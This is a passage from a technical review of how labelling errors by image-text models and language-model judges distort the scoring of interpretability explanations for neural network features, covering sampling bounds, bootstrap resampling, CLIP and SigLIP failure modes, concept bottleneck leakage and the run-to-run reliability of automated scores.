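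Such errors are probably common, because a feature that responds to water and a labeller that treats water as a sign of ducks may well have learned from similar pictures. The test material can also contribute, because a scorer that used the shortcut Chen found in the Neuronpedia items would make errors that depend on the feature's activation.

Research with automatically labelled text has the same problem. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug study in which an AI system reads 10,000 patient records and marks those that mention a side effect. The true effect of the drug, as a regression coefficient, was 1.0. They compared three labellers:

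- One flipped 15% of all labels at random, and the estimated effect was 0.62.
- One missed 25% of the side effects among patients who took the drug and 1% among the others. Its accuracy was 93.6%, but the estimate was 0.37.
- One missed 3% among patients who took the drug and 30% among the others. Its accuracy was 93.8%, and the estimate was 1.43.

The least accurate labeller came closest to the truth. For a feature, activation corresponds to the drug, and the second and third labellers make errors that depend on activation. Yang and Wang found a similar pattern in real data when they had eight language models re-mark essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The model that correlated best with the human graders (0.73) gave a fairly modest estimate of the programme's effect. A model with a correlation of 0.65 gave the largest of the eight estimates and the closest to the human graders'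 result. So a labeller's overall agreement with people is a weak guide to the bias it will cause.

### What more data can guarantee

The wrong concept can also score highest by chance, because the probing dataset is only a sample. Yan and colleagues worked out how much this can matter by treating the search for an explanation as machine learning in reverse, where the search is for a concept that matches a fixed network rather than a network that matches fixed labels. This lets them use the standard theory of how far a result on a sample can differ from the result on unlimited data.

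Suppose a labeller chooses the concept with the highest observed score from a finite list, using inputs drawn independently from one source. Let r be a margin such that, with high probability, every candidate's observed score is within r of the score it would have on unlimited inputs. When this holds, the best concept's observed score is at most r too low and any other candidate's is at most r too high, so the chosen concept's score on unlimited inputs is at most 2r below the best concept's.

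The size of r depends on the metric. For accuracy, with n inputs, |C| candidates and a permitted failure probability of δ,

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023 and the guaranteed gap 2r is 0.046. Halving the gap takes four times as many inputs. The number of candidates matters much less because the gap depends only on its logarithm. Increasing the number of candidates to 20,000 raises the gap only to 0.052.

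Rare concepts make the guarantee much weaker for other metrics. For AUC, the formula uses 2ρ(1−ρ)n in place of 2n, where ρ is the share of inputs with the label. When 1% of inputs have the label, r rises to 0.23. When 0.1% do, r is 0.73, and the guarantee is useless because AUC cannot exceed 1. For IoU, n becomes the number of inputs that are active, labelled or both. If a feature is active on 100 images and a candidate's labels fall on the same 100, r is 0.23 even in a dataset of 10,000 images.

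Yan and colleagues checked these patterns by simulating 1,000 datasets for a concept present in one input in a thousand. AUC and score precision needed far more data than IoU and score recall to settle near their true values. (The paper uses the terms precision and recall the other way round.) Accuracy settled fastest, but that is no reason to prefer it. For the lizard feature, a concept that appears in 100 entirely different pictures has an accuracy of 0.98, while the right concept has an accuracy of 1. That difference of 0.02 is smaller than the guaranteed gap of 0.046, so the guarantee can't separate the two concepts.

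### Resampling the dataset

These bounds describe the worst case and don't show whether a particular explanation is unreliable. To check that, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating how much a result depends on the sample. They draw 100 new datasets from the probing dataset, each as large as the original. They draw with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They then search for the explanation on each new dataset and count how often the search selects each concept. Starting with the most frequently selected concept, they add concepts to a set until it covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. This gives them a short list of candidate explanations instead of a single phrase.

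They applied this to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses CLIP as the labeller. For neurons in ResNet-50, Network Dissection chose its most frequent concept in 79% of the runs on average, and CLIP-Dissect did so in 67%. About two concepts covered 90% of the runs for Network Dissection, and about three did for CLIP-Dissect. The results varied a lot between networks. In ConvNeXt-Base, another image classifier, Network Dissection chose its top concept in only 28% of the runs, and it took seven concepts to cover 90%. The procedure takes little extra computation because the activations need computing only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added about 30% to the running time.

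Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. A concept outside the set won at most 5 of the 100 runs, which is unlikely for a concept that usually wins. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the candidate list and would lead every other candidate by some margin Δ on unlimited data. It also treats the runs as independent repetitions of the experiment, but all 100 datasets come from the same original, so any peculiarity of that sample carries over to every run. The guarantee is therefore better read as approximate.

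### Adding labelling errors to the bound

The theory covers sampling errors. It takes the labelling function as given, whether the labels come from people or from SigLIP, so "the best concept" means the best one according to those labels. The following extension to labelling errors is derived here and is not part of the paper.

Suppose that on unlimited inputs, the labeller's mistakes shift every candidate's score by at most b, up or down. Then

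true score of the winner
≥ its score with the given labels on unlimited inputs − b
≥ its observed score − r − b
≥ the observed score of the truly best concept − r − b
≥ the true score of the best concept − 2r − 2b

The third step holds because the winner has the highest observed score. The last step uses both margins again, now for the best concept. The guaranteed gap has grown from 2r to 2r + 2b.

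More data reduces r but not b. In the duck example, with 1,000 candidates, r for IoU is about 0.07 with 10,000 images and would fall to about 0.007 with a million. The labeller would still mark ducks on 60% of the water without ducks, and the score for "duck" would still be 0.54 too high.

Resampling doesn't help either, since every new dataset contains the same wrong labels. The score of "duck" would typically vary by about 0.015 between runs, much less than its lead of 0.13 over "water", so "duck" would win practically every run and be the only candidate explanation. An explanation may therefore be stable only because the labeller makes the same mistake every time. The proof for the bootstrap doesn't apply here because it assumes that the right concept leads under the given labels. If the right concept leads by Δ under the true labels, it is certain to keep its lead under the given labels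 only when b is less than Δ/2.

The bound can be tightened. Shifting every score by the same amount does not change their order, so b only needs to be half the range of the shifts. In the example, the shifts range from −0.50 for "water" to +0.54 for "duck", so b is 0.52 and the bound, 2b, is 1.04. The actual loss from choosing "duck" is 0.91.

A longer list of candidates is also riskier than the formula for r suggests. Adding candidates hardly changes r, but b has to cover the worst-labelled concept on the list, and the labeller may wrongly detect any new phrase in images that don't show it. Checking a handful of images labelled with the winning concept would quickly expose this kind of mistake, since 546 of the 646 "duck" labels are wrong. It is harder to discover that the labeller has underrated the right concept, because that concept could be any of the losing candidates.

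## Image–text models as labellers

Image–text models such as CLIP and SigLIP are popular labellers for vision features because they need very little compute. But many of their mistakes, such as the false "duck" labels on pictures of water, depend on what else is in the picture.

### From a similarity to a label

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained both on hundreds of millions of captioned images, until the list for an image pointed in nearly the same direction as the list for its own caption and away from the lists for other captions. The similarity of an image x and a phrase t is the cosine of the angle between their lists, E(x) and E(t):

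sim(x, t) = E(x) · E(t) / ( |E(x)| |E(t)| )

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, but even a good match between a photograph and a phrase often scores only about 0.3. Training compares an image's similarity to its own caption with its similarity to other captions, so only the differences matter, and no particular value means that a concept is present.

SigLIP, a later model from Google, treats every pair of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question, so its output can be read as the probability that the caption belongs to the image. This is different from the probability that the image contains a concept. People who caption a street scene seldom mention the lampposts, so a picture full of lampposts may still be a poor match for "lamppost".

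CLIP-Dissect uses these similarities without a threshold. For each image, it converts the similarities to all candidate phrases into shares that add up to 1. A phrase scores well if its share is high on the images where the feature is most active, after a correction for phrases that have a high share everywhere. An image's label for a phrase therefore depends on the other phrases in the list. Suppose the list contains only "lizard" and "rock", and an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "lizard" and 0.26 to "rock". With the multiplier of 100 from CLIP's training, "lizard" gets a share of 0.88. Adding "iguana", with a similarity of 0.29, lowers the share of "lizard" to 0.26.

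*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a different approach, which explains a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. Where dataset labels are lacking, it converts SigLIP's similarities into probabilities with two calibration parameters, a and b:

given label = σ(a · sim(x, t) + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng chose a and b so that the results matched the known labels of ImageNet's validation images as closely as possible. They extended these labels with broader categories from WordNet.

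### Where the error rates come from

An image–text model has a sensitivity and specificity only once someone chooses a rule for turning its similarities into labels. Suppose pictures of lizards have an average similarity of 0.28 to "lizard", other pictures average 0.20, and the similarities in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. In a set of 10,000 pictures with 100 lizards, three thresholds give the following labels. The last column is the correlation between the labels and a feature that is active on exactly the lizards.

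| Threshold | Lizards found | False positives | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 91 | 903 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 0.28 | 50 | 38 | 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 25 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.9996 | 0.46 |

The threshold of 0.24 separates the two groups best by the usual measure (J = 0.82), but it gives the lowest correlation, because false positives greatly reduce the correlation when a concept is rare.

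A threshold that suits one concept may not suit another. Suppose all similarities for another phrase are 0.03 lower, perhaps because its wording is unusual in captions. The model separates images with the concept from those without it just as well, but at a threshold of 0.28 it finds only 16 of 100 positives, and the correlation for a perfect feature falls from 0.53 to 0.38. A worse explanation with more common wording could then score higher.

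Calibrated probabilities remove the need to choose a threshold. No other label computed from the similarity correlates more strongly with a perfect feature than the true probability that the concept is present. But the right calibration also varies between concepts. In the lizard example, the probability reaches one half at a similarity of 0.292. If the concept were present in 10% of the pictures instead of 1%, that point would be 0.265. A single pair of a and b fitted for all concepts must therefore be a compromise between rare and common ones.

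### Negation, attributes and written words

Calibration cannot add information that the similarity score lacks. Captions describe what a picture shows and seldom mention what is missing, so CLIP has had few examples from which to learn the difference between "beard" and "no beard". If CLIP gives the two phrases similar embeddings, "no beard" can become the explanation of a feature that is active on bearded faces.

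Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, trained classifiers on concept labels from image–text models. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the CLIP-based classifiers mixed up "no beard", "goatee" and "smiling" with other concepts the most. This is consistent with a weakness with negation, but it is not a clean test, because a goatee rules out "no beard" by definition. Researchers can easily avoid the problem by labelling the images for "beard" and reversing the answers, as Mu and Andreas did with their NOT operator.

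A related difficulty is telling which attribute belongs to which object. A red cube on a blue floor and a blue cube on a red floor match the same words. If the similarity reflects the words but not how they combine, a feature for red cubes may get the explanation "red floor". Shapes3D, one of the datasets Debole and colleagues used, comes close to testing this because its concepts include the same ten colours for the floor, the wall and the object. CLIP's labels there were right only about a third of the time. Debole and colleagues suggest a different cause, that the images are computer renderings unlike CLIP's training data, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

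Text in a picture can also override what the picture shows. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A feature that responds to any printed label could therefore be named after whichever product is written on the labels in its top images.

Multimodal language models, which process an image and a question together, should have less trouble with all three problems. But explanation tools still use the older design, so its weaknesses remain relevant. In 2026, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* chose its explanations with CLIP and tested them with SigLIP, and *LINE* also used SigLIP as a check.

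### Objects inferred from their surroundings

The best recent evidence concerns errors of context, like the earlier example of "canoeing" detected on an empty lake. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* reports several explanations with similar errors. Existing CLIP-based methods labelled a sparse-autoencoder feature that responded to spider webs as "garden spider" or "spider". A ResNet-50 neuron for a type of palm was labelled "resort area".

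Some of these cases are not labelling errors in the strict sense. Nearly all the top images for the web feature contained a spider, so "spider" was a correct label for them. The fifth-strongest image, a web without a spider, was one of the few clues that the explanation was wrong. A method that uses only the top images cannot determine whether the labeller reports a spider for every web or the webs in those images all have spiders.

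The paper's remedy is to pair each top image x⁺ with a similar image x⁻ on which the feature is only weakly active, and to subtract what the two have in common:

v = E(x⁺) − γ · (E(x⁺) · E(x⁻)) · E(x⁻)

Here both lists of numbers are vectors of length 1, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. The method then looks for the phrase closest to the combined remainders. For the web feature, the paired images contained spiders and insects but no webs, and the closest phrase was "spider web". Pictures generated from the new explanations activated the features 6% more strongly than those generated from CLIP-Dissect's, averaged over four networks and three lists of candidates.

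Subtracting too much causes new errors. One elephant feature was paired with pictures of other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting everything the two sets of images shared also removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, and the explanation became "elephant tree", a plant. Halving the subtraction strength, γ, gave "African elephant". In a test on skin images, the paired pictures were so alike (an average similarity of 0.96) that full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect. Half-strength subtraction did best when the candidates included phrases written with the paired images in mind.

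### Three labellers against reference labels

Debole and colleagues compared labels from three image–text models with existing annotations. The models were CLIP, Grounding DINO (a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase) and a small version of LLaVA (a language model that answers questions about images). The annotations came from three datasets, Shapes3D, CUB (bird photographs) and CelebA (the celebrity portraits). They call these annotations expert labels, but those for Shapes3D come from the program that drew the images, and those for CUB come from crowd workers.

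The first number in the table is precision, the share of a labeller's positive labels that are right. The second is recall, or sensitivity. Both are averages over the concepts.

| Labeller | Shapes3D (42 concepts) | CelebA (39) | CUB (112) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

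No labeller was best everywhere. On Shapes3D, LLaVA did hardly better than picking the floor colour, wall colour, object colour, size and shape at random, which would be right about 12% of the time, averaged over the concepts. The models must know words like "red" and "cube", so the paper's hypothesis is that they struggle because the rendered scenes differ from their training images. If so, a labeller that works well on photographs could give an almost arbitrary explanation of a feature in a network for renderings, medical scans or satellite pictures.

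Debole and colleagues obtained the figures for CLIP by training a separate classifier for each concept on CLIP's embeddings. The figures therefore measure how well such classifiers can detect the concepts. Labelling images by CLIP's similarity score between image and phrase, which the figures do not measure, might be less accurate.

The good results on CUB may also be partly due to information about the bird's species. The question to LLaVA began by stating the image's class. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that the original software for labelling with Grounding DINO looks for a concept only in images of classes to which someone has already assigned it. If Debole and colleagues kept this design, Grounding DINO could not have marked a yellow belly on a species not assigned that concept.

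As with the spam filter, precision depends on prevalence. Suppose a concept is present in 10% of images, and CLIP labels it with the average precision and sensitivity from CUB, 0.53 and 0.58. The specificity is then 0.94, and a perfect feature would have a correlation of 0.50 with the labels. If only 1% of images in a probing dataset have the concept, the same error rates give a precision of 0.09 and a correlation of 0.22.

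### Good predictions from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then used the labels to train concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first predict a list of concepts, such as "yellow belly" and "hooked beak", and then predict the class from those concepts alone, which is supposed to make their decisions readable. In each cell below, the first number is the F1-score for predicting the class, and the second measures how well the predicted concepts match the reference labels.

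| Source of the concept labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference annotations | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

(The paper describes the second number as an area under the ROC curve. Since many values lie far below 0.5, which random guessing would achieve, it is safer to use them only for comparing models with one another.)

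With CLIP's labels, the classifier recognised birds about as well as with the reference annotations, although its concepts were far worse. This is possible because the concept layer passes on graded numbers, which can carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concept's name. This is called leakage. De Santis and colleagues demonstrated it on CUB. They replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", had Grounding DINO label them using the original software, and retrained the classifier. It came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two of these meaningless concepts per prediction.

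Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested the same thing by correcting the concepts. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, so they knew the true value of every body-part concept, and had CLIP label the parts for training. The resulting bottleneck model correctly identified 71.9% of the robots. When they replaced all its predicted concepts with the true values, accuracy fell to 53.6%. Averaged over correcting one, three and all concepts, the loss was 14.7 percentage points. Rounding the model's own concept predictions to yes or no caused a similar drop, so the model must have relied on the graded numbers rather than the concepts. Corrections helped when the model was trained on accurate concept labels.

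A classifier's success with a set of labels is therefore no evidence that the labels are right. Anyone using them to explain features has to check them directly.

Skirzyński and colleagues also had a language model correct the concepts by looking at the robot pictures, and compared it with a simulated expert. Both were right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect ones would have brought, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The expert was equally reliable on every body part, whereas the language model made most of its errors on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

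### Do larger models label better?

Debole and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, such as the vision version of Llama 3.2, might label better, but did not test them because such models are rarely used for labelling due to their cost.

De Santis and colleagues have since tested GPT-4.1, a much larger model, on CUB. For each of 293 bird attributes, they took 25 random images and compared the model's answers with the crowd annotators'.

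| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The concept's name and a grid of 25 images | 65.9% |
| The same, plus 25 example images of the concept | 69.5% |
| The name, the examples and one image at a time | 74.0% |

The crowd labels are themselves unreliable, because each came from a single non-expert and attributes such as "red belly" and "rufous belly" are hard to tell apart. The figures therefore understate GPT-4.1's accuracy by an unknown amount. They also don't separate misses from false positives. If most of the random images lacked the attribute, a labeller that always answered "no" could have had a higher accuracy. The comparison between the rows is more informative, and it shows that the same model's accuracy depends on how it is asked. Asking about one image at a time is the most accurate method but takes 25 times as many requests. De Santis and colleagues put the cost of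 labelling their ImageNet concepts this way at $9,250 instead of $370.

Showing the labeller example images can bias the test of an explanation. The experiment used true examples of the concept, but the actual pipeline uses the 25 images that most strongly activate the feature. If the proposed name is wrong, a labeller that has seen these images may mark whatever they have in common instead of what the name describes. Its errors would then depend on the activation, and the wrong name would score too high.

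### What random errors do to a classifier

The errors of image–text models are hard to vary in a controlled way, so Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped a chosen share of existing labels. With 40% of the concept labels flipped on CUB, the share of birds the classifier identified correctly fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. A measure of how well the network's internal representations match the true concepts fell from 84.3% to 58.4%. Even 10% noise lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. At 30% noise, accuracy fell by 51 points on CUB but only 9.4 on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs.

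Average concept accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%, which understates the damage because it was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. At 40% noise, the classifier was right about these concepts only 39.6% of the time, worse than random guessing, while its accuracy on the rest remained at 98.6%. For 189 of the 200 bird species, the five concepts that mattered most for recognising the species all belonged to this vulnerable 23%.

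Park and colleagues suspect that label noise harms rare concepts most, and a simple calculation supports this. CUB has about 4,800 training images. If a concept is present in 480 of them and 40% of the labels are flipped, 288 images keep a correct positive label and 1,728 gain a false one. Only 14% of the positive labels are then correct, and the concept appears to be present in 2,016 images. A concept that is really in half the images would be labelled present in 2,400, so the difference in frequency between rare and common concepts almost disappears. The paper likewise reports that most concepts occur about 2,000 times at 40% noise.

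The paper proposes two remedies. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the network so that small changes to its weights hardly affect its errors. This makes the network less likely to memorise individual wrong labels. On CUB, it raised classification accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40% noise. It also added 4.7 points with no noise, so much of the benefit may have little to do with wrong labels.

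The second remedy is to have a person correct the concepts about which the trained classifier is least certain, since these tend to be the vulnerable ones. This makes good use of limited time, but errors in the training labels limit how much it can help. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept in a conventionally trained model, accuracy reached 99.8% if the training labels were clean but only 53.1% if 40% of them were wrong. Correcting labels before training is clearly better than correcting predictions afterwards.

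The uneven damage carries over to explanations of features, because a labeller that does well on average can still be useless for the few concepts that a particular feature depends on. The collapse to 4% does not carry over directly, because scoring an explanation involves no training on the labels. The flips were also unrelated to the content of the images, unlike the mistakes of an image–text model.

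### Testing an explanation instead of trusting one similarity

Two methods from 2026 reduce the reliance on a single similarity. *LINE*, which corrected "pool table" to "weightlifting" in the earlier example, starts from a scoreboard of ten ImageNet classes. In each of ten rounds, a language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new phrase, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the feature's average activation on these pictures becomes the phrase's score. The language model then proposes one broader phrase that sums up the three highest-scoring ones. For 25% of the neurons on average, the winning phrase was not in the original vocabulary.

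This scoring counts every picture generated from a phrase as showing it, so it does not use CLIP. Labelling errors come instead from the generator, which may fail to draw what the phrase describes, as it does for "weighted axis" in the paper. Like score precision, this measure ignores pictures without the concept, so it cannot distinguish "dog" from "pet".

LINE had an average AUC of 0.95 on a benchmark that also uses generated pictures, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this lead came from using the same image generator as the benchmark. With a different generator, LINE's scores dropped but stayed above those of the other methods. On real images with SigLIP's labels, where the choice of generator made no difference, LINE's average correlation was 0.047 and CLIP-Dissect's was 0.024, so neither method's phrases predicted much of the neurons' activity.

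The other method tests the finished explanation. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) do this with measures they call semantic label quality. They take up to 100 images on which a feature is active and 100 on which it is not, and use GPT-4.1 to classify whether the proposed phrase applies to each. They measure the explanation's quality by the F1-score of these answers against the activations, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

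The measure was checked on computer-generated faces with known attributes, using a direction trained in the network to detect each attribute. The attributes' true names scored 88.2% on average, and names GPT-4.1 proposed from sample images scored 85.2%. The three-point gap is reassuring about the method as a whole but less so about individual names, because the gap was this small even though the proposed names included "Dark/Black Lipstick" for red lipstick and "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)" for dark hair.

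An appendix to the paper explains why a wrong name can score well. Suppose a feature follows its true concept with an F1-score of φ, and a wrong label overlaps with that concept to a degree c, meaning that a share c of the images with either one also have the other. If the feature's errors are unrelated to this overlap, the wrong label's precision is about c · φ, because the feature must be right about the true concept and the wrong label must also apply. The same holds for its recall, and so

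observed F1 ≈ c · φ

With φ = 0.95 and c = 0.9, a wrong label scores 0.86, the same as a correct label on a somewhat less reliable feature would. The formula assumes that GPT-4.1 applies the phrase correctly, so its labelling errors are a further source of confusion.

Telling the two cases apart requires images in which the true concept and the wrongly named one do not occur together. Such images are rare in real collections, so Meissen and colleagues also generated pairs of images meant to differ only in the feature's concept and showed them to GPT-4.1 when it proposed names. For faces, where glasses or a hat can be removed without changing much else, this raised the quality score from 65.9% with random comparison images to 67.2%. It lowered the score from 68.4% to 60.5% for tissue samples and from 69.6% to 65.2% for satellite pictures. Many concepts in these two collections fill the whole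 image, such as open water, and it is unclear what the image should show without them.

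## Language models as explainers and judges

For features of language models, both the explainer and the scorer are usually language models. The explainer writes a description of a feature based on the passages where it is most active, and the scorer uses that description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. People seldom check either step.

Mistakes in this loop can now have consequences outside research, because a monitor that relies on a wrong description will check for the wrong thing. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

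### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Suppose a feature is active on the names of months, and the explainer has correctly described it as "months of the year". In the passage "The court met again in March", only the last word activates it. Researchers use such passages in three main tests:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature will be on every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Here it should give "March" a high number and the other words a 0. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, calculated over all tokens of all test passages together.
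- In detection, the scorer sees whole passages and says which of them fit the description. Some activate the feature and others don't. The score is an AUC or a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive ones.
- In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the description. It should accept a version that marks "March" and reject one that marks "court". The score is of the same kind as for detection.

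Detection is much cheaper than simulation. Chen cites estimates for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model of about $3,600 to score 100,000 features by simulation and $588 by detection. But a wrong description can pass detection more easily. If all the active passages happened to come from court reports, "legal proceedings" would score well in detection and badly in fuzzing, because "March" is not a legal term. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats a high detection score with a low fuzzing score as a hint that the explainer recognised the context but overlooked the tokens.

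### Telling the explainer's errors from the scorer's

If the explainer describes the month feature as "dates", the scorer will predict that the feature activates on "1990" in "March 1990". The scorer has applied the description correctly, so the error is the explainer's. If the description is "months of the year" and the scorer accepts the verb "march" in "The soldiers march at dawn", the scorer has made a labelling error, which lowers the score just as the explainer's error does.

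A short calculation shows how the two kinds of error combine. Let the true label be whether a passage fits the description as written, and let Se and Sp be the scorer's sensitivity and specificity for that question. A share r₁ of the active test passages really fits the description, and so does a share r₀ of the inactive ones. If the scorer's errors are activation-independent, then

share of active passages accepted = (1 − Sp) + J · r₁

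share of inactive passages accepted = (1 − Sp) + J · r₀

Balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the difference between these shares, so

observed balanced accuracy − ½ = J · ½(r₁ − r₀) = J · (balanced accuracy with a perfect scorer − ½)

A score of 0.75 could therefore come from a perfect description and a scorer that is right about 75% of active passages and 75% of inactive ones (J = 0.5). It could also come from a perfect scorer and a description that covers only half of the active passages and none of the inactive ones.

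A score can also fall or rise because the feature has no single pattern to describe, or because the test passages are unrepresentative or reveal the answer.

### What lies behind a score of zero

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) traced failures to their sources by hand in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained language models to describe a feature from its direction inside the network, without reading any example passages. The features came from sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, and the training labels were the automatic descriptions stored on Neuronpedia.

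Li and colleagues tested the trained explainers on unseen features, using GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. It rated the similarity between each new description and the stored one from 0 to 1. They instructed it to assess whether the new description was accurate about when the feature activates, but gave it only the two descriptions and no activations.

Li and colleagues then examined 100 answers that the judge had scored zero:

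| Source of the problem | Share of the zeros |
|---|---|
| The stored label was noisy, ambiguous or wrong | 43.5% |
| The trained explainer was wrong | about 27% |
| The feature was active too rarely to characterise | 18% |
| The judge rejected a description that matched | 11% |

In one case, the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The stored label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The trained explainer's description, "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", was correct but scored zero.

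So more than half of the zeros were not due to errors by the explainer. But 43.5% is a share of the zeros, and it can't be read as the share of all stored labels that are wrong. Bad labels are to be expected among the zeros, since a good explainer's output won't match them. An explainer that repeats a wrong label gets a perfect score, and Li and colleagues did not examine the high scores. The 11% therefore covers only cases in which the judge was too strict.

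In a separate check of the judge, a person and the judge each compared 100 pairs of answers and decided which description was closer to its stored label, or called it a tie. They agreed exactly on 64 pairs and had opposite preferences on 3. The reported agreement of 81.25% includes partial credit for near misses.

### How label errors pass into trained explainers

Li and colleagues also scored the descriptions by simulation, which uses the feature's actual activations. The two measures did not always agree:

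| Source of the description | Similarity to stored label | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 0.762 | 0.451 |
| Stored label of the most similar training feature | 0.585 | 0.337 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 0.401 | 0.364 |
| Stored label of the feature itself | 1 | 0.433 |

Copying the label of a similar feature beat the untrained model by a wide margin on similarity but lost to it on simulation. Taking the best of five attempts favours the untrained model. A likely reason for the similarity result is that copied labels share the style and conventions of the stored labels they are judged against.

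The trained explainer also did slightly better in simulation than the labels it had learned from. This can happen if many of the labels' errors are random. Suppose 20% of the training labels are wrong, with no shared pattern to the errors. The explainer is also trained on many similar features with correct labels, so it learns the right descriptions and disagrees with the 20% of stored labels that are wrong. If the judge compares its descriptions with equally faulty labels, the explainer can score no more than about 0.8, even though all its descriptions are correct.

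Suppose the 20% of labels that are wrong all contain the same error, because the original labeller always named a topic when a feature really responded to a word ending. The explainer can learn this error as easily as any other pattern. It will then match the stored labels every time and score 1, even though 20% of its descriptions are wrong. Consistent errors are therefore more harmful than inconsistent ones, and they also raise the score.

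Simulation would normally help expose such a tendency. But Li and colleagues trained their simulator on Neuronpedia labels too, so it may have learned that "chemistry" is the usual label for a feature that responds to words ending in "-ine". A scorer not trained on these labels would provide a more convincing test.

### Scores that change from run to run

Before asking whether a score is right, one can ask whether it would come out the same again. In the study that found the draw of example passages to matter far more than the autoencoder's design, van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the pipeline at a time for two models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. They varied:

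- the corpus, which was the Pile (a mixed collection of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub;
- the draw, with five random selections of 10 passages from the 100 on which the feature was most active;
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the variance between features with the variance within a feature from run to run:

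ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature's two scores are identical. An ICC near 0 means that they are hardly more alike than the scores of two different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or higher are good. In each cell below, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B. Purity is the FADE measure of whether strong activations occur only where the concept is present.

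| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Changing the wording has little effect on scores, except in fuzzing, but changing the passages has a very large effect, even when every draw comes from the same feature's 100 most active passages. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. The average over all features barely moved, so looking only at averages would miss the problem. Comparing the explanations would miss it too, because they remained similar even when their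 scores differed.

The corpus row is harder to interpret because some features should score differently on different corpora, such as a feature for programming terms on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But the Pile and C4 both contain general web text, and their ten best features in simulation overlapped only 0.68 times as much as expected by chance.

A low ICC can also mean that the features are about equally good, because there is then little variance between them. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for every token, but its printed prompt calls for one number per text, so the results in the simulation column may not apply to other versions of the test.

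Averaging over several draws helps when the ICC is positive. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, the average of k runs has a reliability of

k · ICC / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC)

Detection on Pythia-160M would need 14 draws to reach 0.75. The estimated ICC for simulation is below zero, so these data give no reason to expect that any number of draws would be enough.

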